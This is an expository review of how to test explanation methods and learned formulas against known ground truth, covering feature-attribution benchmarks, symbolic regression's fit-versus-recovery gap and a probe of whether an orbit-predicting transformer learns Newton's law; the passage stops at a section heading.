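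The test in *AttributionLab* doesn't quite prove its conclusion that the network completely ignored the central objects. A network could add 2 for one edge object and −2 for the other, 0.5 or −0.5 for the central object, and a constant of 1, then choose the class by the sign of the total. It would classify the full images correctly, with totals of 3.5 and −1.5, and also the edge objects alone, with totals of 3 and −1. The central objects alone would give totals of 1.5 and 0.5, so the network would put both in the same class and get 50% accuracy, even though the central objects affect the total. Comparing the totals instead of the chosen classes would show whether the central objects had any effect. Either way, the perfect accuracy did not show that the network used both objects as designed, and more images would not have helped if the two objects had always appeared together.

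### How redundancy makes accuracy uninformative

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, had already found this problem in a published test. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues made a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Their network was accurate on backgrounds alone, so they argued that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues verified that a network trained on this dataset is accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. They also pointed out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows the outline of a dog.

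Suppose a dataset has 50 photographs of dogs labeled "positive" and 50 of birds labeled "negative". Every dog photograph has a watermark and no bird photograph does. A network can get every label right by using the animal, the watermark or both, so perfect accuracy doesn't show which it uses.

Zhou and colleagues remove this redundancy in two steps:

1. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
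2. Add the planted feature according to the new label, so that in this example every positive photograph has a watermark and no negative one does.

A network that ignores the watermark now has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$. The table gives the expected accuracy of three rules.

| Rule for answering "positive" | Original labels | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal is a dog | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
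| There is a watermark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of these | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The original photographs include only two of the four combinations of animal and watermark, and the three rules agree on both. Relabelling adds dogs without watermarks and birds with them, on which the rules disagree. At $r = 0.5$, a network with an accuracy of 0.95 differs from the watermark rule on at most 5% of photographs. At $r = 0.8$, an expected accuracy of 0.9 proves that a network uses the watermark, but it may also use the animal, as the "either" rule does.

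Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds, with $r = 0.5$ and one of five planted features, such as a watermark or a blurred border. 70% of the networks had a test accuracy above 95%. On 200 test images, a network that ignored the planted feature would have less than one chance in $10^{43}$ of scoring that high. These networks therefore certainly used the planted features, but none of the five explanation methods consistently gave those features nearly all the attribution. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside the planted region, but this region covered 40% of the image on average.

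The planted region has to include every place where a planted feature could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can check only the top and answer "negative" when it finds nothing there, so an explanation that highlights the empty top edge of a negative image is correct.

Accuracy also can't show which pixels within the region the network uses. The watermarks consisted of the letters "IMG" and four digits, and a network could recognise one from a single letter. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by adding up the attribution over the whole region. A stricter, pixel-by-pixel comparison would be affected by the same redundancy on a smaller scale.

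### Networks with hand-set weights

The remedy in *AttributionLab* is to skip training and set the network's weights by hand. The main example is a network that finds which of several coloured patches covers the most pixels. It first has to recognise a colour, which it does by checking the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately. For whole numbers, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\bigr)$$

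equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The difference between two such functions picks out a single number:

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr).$$

This equals 1 only at $x = N$. To detect the colour $(R, G, B)$, the network adds up the three checks and subtracts 2:

$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr).$$

For the orange (255, 127, 0), an exact match passes all three checks and gives 3 − 2 = 1, while the pixel (255, 127, 3) passes two and gives 0. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every pixel in a patch changes its colour's count by 1, so all of them are equally relevant. The correct explanation therefore follows from the design.

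If an explanation of such a network is wrong, the error must come from the explanation method. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual image, failed the test with the usual black baseline. It passed when the baseline had the true background colour, a nearly black grey.

*AttributionLab* concedes that hand-set networks may not resemble trained ones, but it uses its network only to find failures. If a method is supposed to work on any network, failing on this one disproves that claim, though passing proves little. This reasoning is sound, but a failure matters less in practice if it occurs only on networks that training would never produce.

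*XAI-Units* provides evidence that explanation methods can perform differently on handcrafted networks and on networks trained for the same tasks. One task was to report whether any of ten inputs is true. Multiplying each input by its gradient gave an attribution error of 3.29 on the handcrafted network and 0.07 on the trained one, although the trained network's own mean squared error was only 0.002. On other tasks, methods that were exact on the handcrafted network had errors on the trained one, but some of those errors may come from imperfect training.

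Trained networks also behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so *AttributionLab* includes a version of its network with extra channels that disrupt the count when an unfamiliar colour appears. A common way of scoring explanations is to insert pixels in order of attribution and measure how the output changes. The rank correlation between these scores and the true quality of the attribution methods was 0.42 on the plain network and 0.02 on the one with extra channels.

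A compromise is to train a network under constraints that force it to compute its answer through known steps, as *InterpBench* (2024) does for transformers. The network's weights then come from training, but the training can fail. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied this procedure to 30 more programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

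### Ground truth in studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now know about the problem, and *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) warns of it. But some recent studies still use a network's accuracy to infer which features it relies on.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) study class activation maps, which combine a network's internal activations into a heat map of the image. Their dataset has six classes of shapes (circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty) on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, with the same distribution of backgrounds in every class. Because the networks had a test accuracy of about 99%, Domeniconi and colleagues "reasonably assume" that the networks rely on the pixels of the shape.

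This design is better than the one with dogs and birds because the background doesn't predict the class, so a network has to use the shape somehow. But they did not test which parts of the shape it uses. Corners and a patch of the interior might be enough to identify a filled square. They score a map by its cosine similarity to the whole shape, which is 1 for a perfect match. If a network used only a tenth of the shape's pixels, a map that marked only those pixels, all equally, would score $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32.

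A network may also use a background that doesn't predict the class. If a pixel's brightness is the sum of a signal and the background, a network can recover the signal by subtracting a nearby background pixel. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor in *Feature salience* (2026). Highlighting the background pixel would correctly show what the network uses, but a test that accepts only the shape's pixels would count it as an error.

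Clark and colleagues checked what their networks used. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs and trained networks to tell the animals apart. They measured performance as the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph. This probability was 0.92 on new photographs watermarked in the same proportions, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals. The networks had therefore relied on the watermark.

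All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in networks trained on photographs where it predicted the animal, but they also highlighted it in networks trained with watermarks that were equally common for every animal, or with no watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variance in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. Some of the highlighting may still be faithful, since networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on marked photographs. Without the comparison, the highlighting would have been taken as evidence that the methods detect a network's reliance on the watermark, which barely affects their maps.

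In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) make a similar check with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They planted a shortcut, such as a coloured patch in the corner, that matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. They then tested the networks with the shortcut assigned at random, with the clothing alone and with the shortcut alone. As the shortcut became more reliable, accuracy on ordinary test images rose even though the networks moved further from the intended rule and their accuracy with random shortcuts fell.

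Penalising attribution outside the clothing during training, which was meant to correct the networks, raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Improved attributions are therefore weak evidence that a network has changed which features it uses.

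Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid relying on accuracy altogether. They start from FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, and define the importance of a part as the change in the network's output when they remove it:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $f$ is here the trained network and $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without part $j$. The FunnyBirds training data include birds with missing parts, so such images are not unfamiliar to the network. This measure describes the network even when it performs poorly, as one of theirs did on outlines of the birds converted into time series.

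Redundancy can still make this method's results misleading if the network itself has learned two features that are each sufficient. If it can recognise a species from either the beak or the wings alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. Removing both would show that they matter.

Redundancy also affects tests that retrain the network. One common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and trains a new network on what is left. A large drop in accuracy counts as a success. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that informative features can remain because the original network never used them. In the example with the original labels, an explanation may correctly show that a network uses only the watermark, but a new network trained without the watermark can learn the animals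 instead and still score 1.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features and removing the rest. Keeping only the watermark gives an accuracy of 1, so the correct explanation passes. But a wrong explanation that ranks the animal highest also passes, because a new network can learn from the animal alone. One of their variants reduces this risk by retraining only the network's final layer, which can use only what the earlier layers already extract from the image.

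## Rediscovering equations from their own data

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Researchers can read the resulting formula directly, whereas they can only infer from experiments which features a trained image network uses. When the data come from a known formula, researchers can check separately how closely the result fits the data and whether it is the same formula.

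### How the search works

Ordinary regression starts with a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form by combining simple operations such as addition, multiplication, logarithms and sines. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a program that receives measurements of an object's mass, acceleration and force and returns $F = ma$.

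Many programs use *genetic programming*, which imitates natural selection:

1. Generate a population of random formulas.
2. Measure how well each one fits the data.
3. Produce new formulas by swapping parts between the best ones and making small random changes.
4. Adjust the constants and return to step 2.

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (*ERBench*, 2026) point out that once such a program has found an accurate formula, it concentrates on similar ones. If that formula has the wrong structure, the program may never reach the right one. In one of their tests, two programs' success rates at recovering $e^x - x^3$ from 100 points depended on the interval the points came from. A program that tries every short formula in turn doesn't have this problem, but the number of formulas grows at least exponentially with the number of operations, so it can only cover formulas with few operations.

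Another approach is to train a transformer on many formulas and their data, so that it can produce a formula for new data almost immediately. Its success also depends on the range of the data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three such transformers on $x^2$, and all three recovered it much less often when the points lay outside the training range.

The data can also be the outputs of another model, such as the forces predicted by a transformer trained on planetary orbits.

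### Two success rates

*Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) introduced SRBench, which compared 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine learning methods on 252 problems. Some of the problems were real datasets with no known formula, and others came from known formulas, many of them from physics. For the known formulas, SRBench has two success rates. The *accuracy rate* is the share of problems on which a method's formula has an R-squared above 0.999 on test data. The *recovery rate* (SRBench calls it the solution rate) is the share on which the learned formula $g$ equals the target $f$ up to a constant shift or scale:

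$$g(x) - f(x) = c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{g(x)}{f(x)} = c \neq 0 \qquad \text{for all } x.$$

Recovery doesn't strictly guarantee a good fit either, because a wrong scale or offset lowers R-squared. This hardly matters in practice, since the programs adjust their constants to the data.

According to *ParFam* (Scholl, Hauger and colleagues, 2023), most methods in 2021 recovered fewer than 30% of the known formulas within eight hours, and noise made the results much worse.

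In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) objected to the physics data in SRBench, where most quantities, including the speed of light, were random numbers between 1 and 5. This made about a quarter of the problems duplicates. For example, the formulas for friction ($F = \mu N$) and for the force on a charge ($F = qE$) both became the product of two numbers between 1 and 5. Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt 120 of the problems with realistic ranges and tested eight methods on them. In *MOSAIC-SR*, Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more methods, including one of their own, on the same problems. The table combines the results for 13 of these methods on easy, medium and hard problems.

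| Method | Tested by | R-squared above 0.999 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC-SR | Zheng and colleagues | 76.3% | 54.0% |
| SBP-GP | Zheng and colleagues | 72.5% | 3.3% |
| TPSR | Zheng and colleagues | 70.2% | 34.8% |
| SR4MDL | Zheng and colleagues | 63.8% | 39.0% |
| uDSR | Matsubara and colleagues | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| GP-GOMEA | Zheng and colleagues | 55.8% | 16.8% |
| PySR | Matsubara and colleagues | 47.5% | 26.7% |
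| DSR | Matsubara and colleagues | 42.5% | 15.8% |
| RSRM | Zheng and colleagues | 41.2% | 0% |
| Operon | Zheng and colleagues | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| E2E | Matsubara and colleagues | 18.3% | 0% |
| AI Feynman | Matsubara and colleagues | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| gplearn | Matsubara and colleagues | 5.0% | 1.7% |

Matsubara and colleagues tested eight methods, which produced 241 formulas with an R-squared above 0.999 but recovered the target only 103 times. So at least 138 of the 241 well-fitting formulas, or 57%, did not count as recoveries of the target.

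The two rates also rank the methods differently. Of those eight, uDSR had the most good fits (70, against 57 for PySR), but PySR recovered more formulas (32 against 24). Matsubara and colleagues had noticed a similar difference in SRBench's own results. The five methods with the best recovery rates on physics formulas, including gplearn, AI Feynman and DSR, were less accurate than methods such as Operon, SBP-GP and GP-GOMEA. They mention this difference while discussing the datasets with no known formula, so the two rankings may come from different problems. But the rankings also differed on the 120 rebuilt problems, where SBP-GP had far more good fits than DSR or AI Feynman and recovered fewer formulas.

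The two teams gave the methods different amounts of time and tuning, so small differences between their results mean little. The gap within each row doesn't depend on comparing the teams' results.

A stricter threshold does not eliminate the gap between fit and recovery. Zheng and colleagues required an R-squared above 0.999999 on six older sets of problems. On one set of 12 formulas, PySR and MOSAIC-SR each reached this score on 11, but PySR recovered one formula and MOSAIC-SR recovered nine. Some of PySR's apparent failures could be correct formulas with slightly inexact constants, but Zheng and colleagues do not separate these from the other failures.

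MOSAIC-SR probably does better because it chooses a formula for its simplicity as well as its fit. A transformer proposes the broad structure of several formulas, and 24 parallel searches then edit them and refit the constants. If any candidates have an R-squared within $10^{-15}$ of 1 on validation data, the program picks the one with the fewest operations.

### A missing logarithm

Kahlmeyer and colleagues give a simple example of how a formula can be wrong and fit almost perfectly. Let the target be $x^2 + \log x$ (the natural logarithm) and the learned formula $x^2$. If $x$ is spread evenly between 10 and 100, the target's outputs have a variance of about 8,535,000. The error is $\log x$, whose mean square is

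$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{90}\int_{10}^{100} (\log x)^2\,dx \approx 15.25.$$

Therefore

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{15.25}{8{,}535{,}000} \approx 0.999998.$$

A program that also fits a constant would do even better. The average of $\log x$ over this range is 3.86, and the formula $x^2 + 3.86$ has an R-squared of 0.99999996, which would pass even the stricter of the two thresholds.

With exact data, a program could still find the missing term, because the errors follow a logarithmic curve exactly. Noise makes this much harder. If the noise has a standard deviation of 29, which is 1% of the outputs' standard deviation, it takes about 22,000 points for the estimated coefficient of $\log x$ to lie three standard errors from zero, even when the coefficient of $x^2$ is known exactly.

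Testing on larger inputs wouldn't help much, because at $x = 1000$ the two formulas differ by only 6.9 on a value of about a million. The difference is easier to see at small inputs. At $x = 0.01$, the target is −4.6 and the learned formula gives 0.0001. Kahlmeyer and colleagues use this example to argue that even tests outside the training range can fail to distinguish a right formula from a wrong one, and that checking for recovery directly is better.

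Matsubara and colleagues warn that if the data cover too narrow a range, a program cannot distinguish the Lorentz transformation of special relativity from the older Galilean one. The two differ by a factor that depends on $v^2/c^2$, where $v$ is the speed of an object and $c$ is the speed of light. At the speed of an airliner, this factor differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion.

### A cooling cup

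Newton's law of cooling describes the temperature of a warm object in a cooler room:

$$T(t) = T_{\text{room}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{room}})\,e^{-kt},$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature and $k$ sets the rate of cooling. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to data from the first 35 minutes, choosing its degree by a standard criterion that penalises extra terms. It was accurate over those 35 minutes, but for later times it predicted temperatures below that of the room. A formula found by PySR on the same data did better outside the training range.

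A cubic polynomial can closely fit the temperature of a cup of tea cooling from 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, with $k = 0.05$ per minute. Over the first 35 minutes, the best cubic has an R-squared of 0.99999 and a typical error of 0.06 °C.

| Time | True temperature | Cubic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 32.2 °C | 32.0 °C |
| 60 minutes | 23.5 °C | 8.1 °C |
| 90 minutes | 20.8 °C | −96 °C |

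The polynomial drops below room temperature after about 51 minutes. Neither a higher score nor more data from the first 35 minutes would prevent this sort of error, because any nonconstant polynomial eventually goes to plus or minus infinity. A reader can therefore rule out the polynomial from its formula alone.

### Formulas with irrelevant variables

Some of the false formulas use the wrong inputs. Matsubara and colleagues added one to three columns of random numbers, unrelated to the output, to a second version of their 120 datasets. DSR still fitted about as many problems (52, up from 51), but the number of formulas it recovered fell from 19 to 4. About 45% of its formulas with an R-squared above 0.999 contained at least one of the irrelevant variables. For E2E, a transformer that outputs formulas directly, the figure was 100%.

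With PySR, by contrast, no formula that contained an irrelevant variable had an R-squared above 0.999. But PySR produced only 11 fits that good, compared with 57 on the original data. MOSAIC-SR was affected less, and its recovery rate fell from 54.0% to 49.7%.

DSR's formulas predict better than this suggests. The added variables are independent of the real inputs, so any variation they cause in a learned formula's output is error. With an R-squared above 0.999, this variation can be at most about 0.1% of the target's variance, so the added variables have little effect on most predictions. But a scientist who read the formula as a law would wrongly conclude that the target depends on them.

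### Secret formulas in ERBench

Most benchmark formulas are public, so a program may have been trained on them. ERBench, published in June 2026, therefore has 1,000 secret formulas as well as 10,000 public ones. Developers download data generated from the secret formulas, run their programs on it and submit the results, but they get back only average scores.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five programs with default settings, and ordinary linear regression for comparison. They measured recovery and two kinds of partial success. To measure partial success, they treated each formula as a tree of operations, variables and constants.

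The *Jaccard index* is the number of distinct subexpressions that the two formulas share, divided by the number that occur in either. For example, $(x + y) \times z$ contains $x$, $y$, $z$, $x + y$ and the whole formula, while $(x + y) + z$ contains the same first four and a different whole formula. The two share four of six subexpressions, so the index is 0.67.

The *tree edit distance* counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one tree into the other. In the same example, only one edit is needed, replacing $\times$ with $+$. Kahlmeyer and colleagues divide this count by the total size of both trees, here 5 + 5, which gives 0.1. But the distances they report for the programs are far above 1, so they are apparently plain edit counts.

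| Program | Recovery | Jaccard index | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.29 | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 0.05 | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0 | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | 0 | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0 | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0 | 0.25 | 14.6 |

Kahlmeyer and colleagues conclude from PySR's Jaccard index that even its incorrect formulas share half their parts with the target. This seems to overstate the overlap, because the average of 0.49 includes the formulas that PySR recovered. If the recovered formulas score 1, the incorrect ones average about 0.28, the same as DSR's.

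Linear regression has the second-best edit distance but recovers no equations. Its formulas are short, so they contain few wrong parts to remove. gplearn has the second-best recovery rate but the worst edit distance. A good score on a measure of partial similarity such as edit distance is therefore weak evidence that a program is close to finding the right formula.

Formulas with similar trees can give different outputs. The two in the example above return 20 and 12 when $x = y = 1$ and $z = 10$. In the missing-logarithm example, the trees of $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$ differ, with a Jaccard index of 0.6 and a normalised edit distance of 0.33, but the outputs are nearly identical between 10 and 100.

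People who compare formulas seem to judge them by structure. Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 researchers and doctoral students to rate how close learned formulas were to the true ones. The ratings correlated at −0.42 with edit distance, where lower means closer, and at 0.005 with R-squared. The question partly explains this result, since they were judging the formulas and not their predictions.

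PySR has trouble mainly with longer formulas. It recovered nearly all the physics equations from the public set that had one to three operations, and almost none that had more than 13.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues also computed the programs' predictive accuracy on ERBench but did not publish the results, so it is unclear how many of the failures were good fits. On the 120 physics problems, all five programs had more good fits than recoveries. E2E, for example, fitted 22 problems well and recovered none. The same probably happened on ERBench, though the size of the gap may differ.

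### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

Measuring the recovery rate requires a program that checks whether two formulas are equivalent. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can do this in every case for formulas built from common functions. If the algebra software fails to simplify a correct but complicated answer, the answer counts as wrong, so recovery rates that rely on such software are lower limits.

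Kahlmeyer and colleagues compared this method with a numerical one. They evaluated both formulas at 1,000 random points, with each input between −100 and 100, and counted them as equivalent if their difference or ratio was constant to within rounding error. This gives an upper limit, because different formulas could happen to agree at every point tested. They found no difference between the two limits and now use only the numerical method, which takes 0.03 seconds instead of 2.55. In a separate test on pairs of physics formulas, both methods were always right, but the unequal pairs were easy to tell apart because one formula had $x + 1$ wherever the other had $x$.

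The numerical method is also a test of fit, but it is far stricter than a threshold of 0.999 and uses inputs from outside the training range. Fit can therefore establish that a formula is right, if the data are exact and the fit is close enough. This is possible because formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and sines are *analytic* wherever they are defined. If two analytic functions agree on an interval, however short, they agree on the whole connected region around it where both are defined. The cubic polynomial for the cup of tea can therefore stay close to the exponential for 35 minutes, but it can't equal the exponential over any interval.

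This argument holds only if two functions agree at every point of an interval. In ERBench, 3,757 of the public formulas come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, and their data are the values at the first 500 whole numbers. Since $\sin(\pi n)$ is zero at every whole number $n$, adding it to one of these formulas still gives an R-squared of exactly 1.

### Noise and real measurements

Noise limits the score that even the true formula can be expected to reach, and on a small test set a false formula can beat the true one by chance. Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) found examples when they updated SRBench in *Call for Action*. They ran 25 methods on 24 datasets, 30 times each. Half of the datasets had no known formula. The others included measurements behind famous laws, such as Edwin Hubble's data on the distances and speeds of galaxies, and data generated from known laws with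 added noise. On Hubble's data, noise kept the accepted law well below a perfect score. The researchers warn that a more complex formula with a higher R-squared is often fitting the noise.

The update ranks methods by accuracy and formula size instead of recovery rate. This makes sense for the datasets with no known formula, where there is nothing to recover. It also gives some protection against overfitting, because an unnecessary term makes a formula larger.

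For the famous laws, Imai Aldeia and colleagues also compared the results with the accepted equations. Only ITEA, a form of genetic programming, recovered any of them. It found Henrietta Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to their pulsation period. On almost every other dataset, the methods found formulas that were larger and more accurate than the accepted one, or smaller and less accurate, but none that was both smaller and more accurate.

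Several of the wrong formulas had excellent scores. For Kepler's third law, by which a planet's orbital period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun, the closest formula was

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78,$$

where $a$ is the distance and both quantities are in standard deviations from their means. Its R-squared was 1.00 to two decimal places. But the function $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, so the predicted period levels off at 2.76 standard deviations above the mean. If the dataset's six points are the planets that Kepler knew, this limit is less than 40 years, and Uranus takes 84.

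The score is also computed from very few points. Imai Aldeia and colleagues kept a quarter of each dataset for testing, so the six-point dataset had at most two test points. For the ideal gas law, with 30 points and 10% noise, a formula that left out the temperature scored 0.99.

The number of laws counted as recovered also depends on how strict the criterion is. Under Hubble's law, a galaxy's speed is proportional to its distance. The closest formula found was a straight line with a small extra constant. Imai Aldeia and colleagues did not count it as a recovery, but they note that it is only a small edit away from the accepted law. This error is much smaller than the one in the formula for Kepler's law, although the Hubble formula's R-squared was only 0.86.

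### When a close formula is enough

Many users of symbolic regression don't need the true formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues accept that in engineering the aim is often to predict well within a known range. The cubic polynomial is enough for someone who only wants to know how warm the tea is during the first half hour, and the formula without the logarithm is good enough for almost anyone whose inputs lie between 10 and 100. The recovery rate counts both formulas as failures, just like a formula that fits nothing. The accuracy rate is more informative for these users, as long as future inputs come from the same range as the test data.

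## A transformer that predicts planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits well also learns the force law behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly but failed every test of whether it had learned Newton's law.

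### Predicting the next position

Each training example was a simulated solar system with one star and up to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues recorded positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, which together covered 100 astronomical units (AU; 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They trained the transformer, which had 109 million parameters, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The training data contained 10 million of these systems, or 20 billion tokens (the separate items in the sequences).

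The transformer's R-squared on new solar systems was above 0.9999. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a planet moves very little in one step. Always predicting the average position on the orbit gave a mean squared error of 0.0753. Predicting that each planet stays where it is reduced the error to 0.000116, an R-squared of 0.998 relative to that average. The transformer reduced it to 0.000000019, an R-squared of 0.9999997. At 100 steps ahead, its R-squared was 0.9997, compared with 0.71 for predicting no movement. These results leave little doubt that it learned to predict positions.

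### A senseless law of gravity

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. To test for this law, Vafa and colleagues *fine-tuned* the transformer, which means that they continued its training on a new task. They first gave it the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

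They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its outputs. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 points and got five different formulas. The first, slightly rearranged, was

$$F \propto \frac{r}{1 + m_2 r}\,\left(1.45 + \sin\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right).$$

For a star of mass 1, this force grows by 26% when the distance doubles from 1 to 2, while the true force falls by 75%. The formula also omits the planet's mass. Another sample gave $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so in units of solar mass this formula is practically a constant.

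Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This seems too strong, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and test systems, so there was only one learned function. More likely, no short formula fits that function, and the search settled on a different poorly fitting formula each time. In either case, the outputs did not follow Newton's law.

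As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its outputs on all five samples, so the data and the search were good enough to find the law. But the comparison was unfair to the transformer, which was given positions and not masses. The force is proportional to the planet's mass $m_1$, but a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about $m_1$. The fine-tuning data did include two correct forces from each test system, but to use them the transformer would have had to memorise a separate factor for each system.

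However, missing masses can't explain all of the failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which cancels the planet's mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits depend on both masses. The formula they recovered was $F \propto m_1 / e^r$, which falls with distance but is not Newton's law.

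### The inductive bias probe

Force is one of many quantities that depend on a system's *state*, which here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some functions over others when several fit the data. A model that has learned to use the state should generalise from a few examples in a way that depends on the state.

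The simplest version is for problems with a limited number of states, such as the positions on a game board:

1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 move sequences each. In each dataset, give every state a random label of 0 or 1, so that sequences leading to the same state have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained model on each dataset.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same new sequences.
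4. Take pairs of sequences and count how often a copy gives both the same label.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to and $g_D$ the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\bigl(g_D(x) = g_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\bigl(g_D(x) = g_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\bigr).$$

The first measure tests whether the model treats equal states alike, and the second tests whether it distinguishes different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a model that gives every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first without distinguishing any states. Accuracy would be the wrong measure, since random labels for some states don't determine the labels of others.

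For orbits, the labels were random linear functions of the state. Vafa and colleagues compared the fine-tuned transformers with simple models that received the state directly. The transformers often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### Results for a line of positions and for Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two problems with simpler states. In the *lattice* problem, an agent on a line of up to five positions can move left, move right or stay put. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. In the board game Othello, different orders of moves can likewise lead to the same board. The table gives results for a five-position lattice and for Othello. It includes four other network designs, all of which process a sequence one step at a time.

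| Model | Lattice: legal moves | Respects state | Distinguishes state | Othello: legal moves | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 100% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 99.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 100% | 0.57 | 0.87 | 99.9% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

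Nearly every top prediction was a legal move, but the probe scores were well below 1. The scores were higher on shorter lattices, with two or three positions.

The mistakes follow a pattern in which the models apparently learned mainly the distinctions that matter for predicting the next move. Two Othello boards can differ and still allow the same moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they were different. On the lattice, where all the inner positions allow the same moves, the corresponding scores were 0.63 and 0.71. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole Othello board, the board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

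The probe's scores also failed to show the benefit of pretraining on Othello. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored about the same as the pretrained one on respecting state (0.71 against 0.70) and higher on distinguishing it (0.84 against 0.62). But pretraining helped on questions about the board. The pretrained transformer correctly identified which player had more tiles 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights.

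Vafa and colleagues combine the two probe scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report that it correlates strongly with accuracy on three questions of this kind, at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They leave out the signs. The correlations calculated from their published scores have the same sizes but are all negative, so across the ten models, pretrained and not, a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. This contradicts their conclusion that models with better probe scores transfer better to new tasks. The low scores on Othello are therefore weak evidence about how useful these models would be for other tasks.

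### Kepler's solution and Newton's

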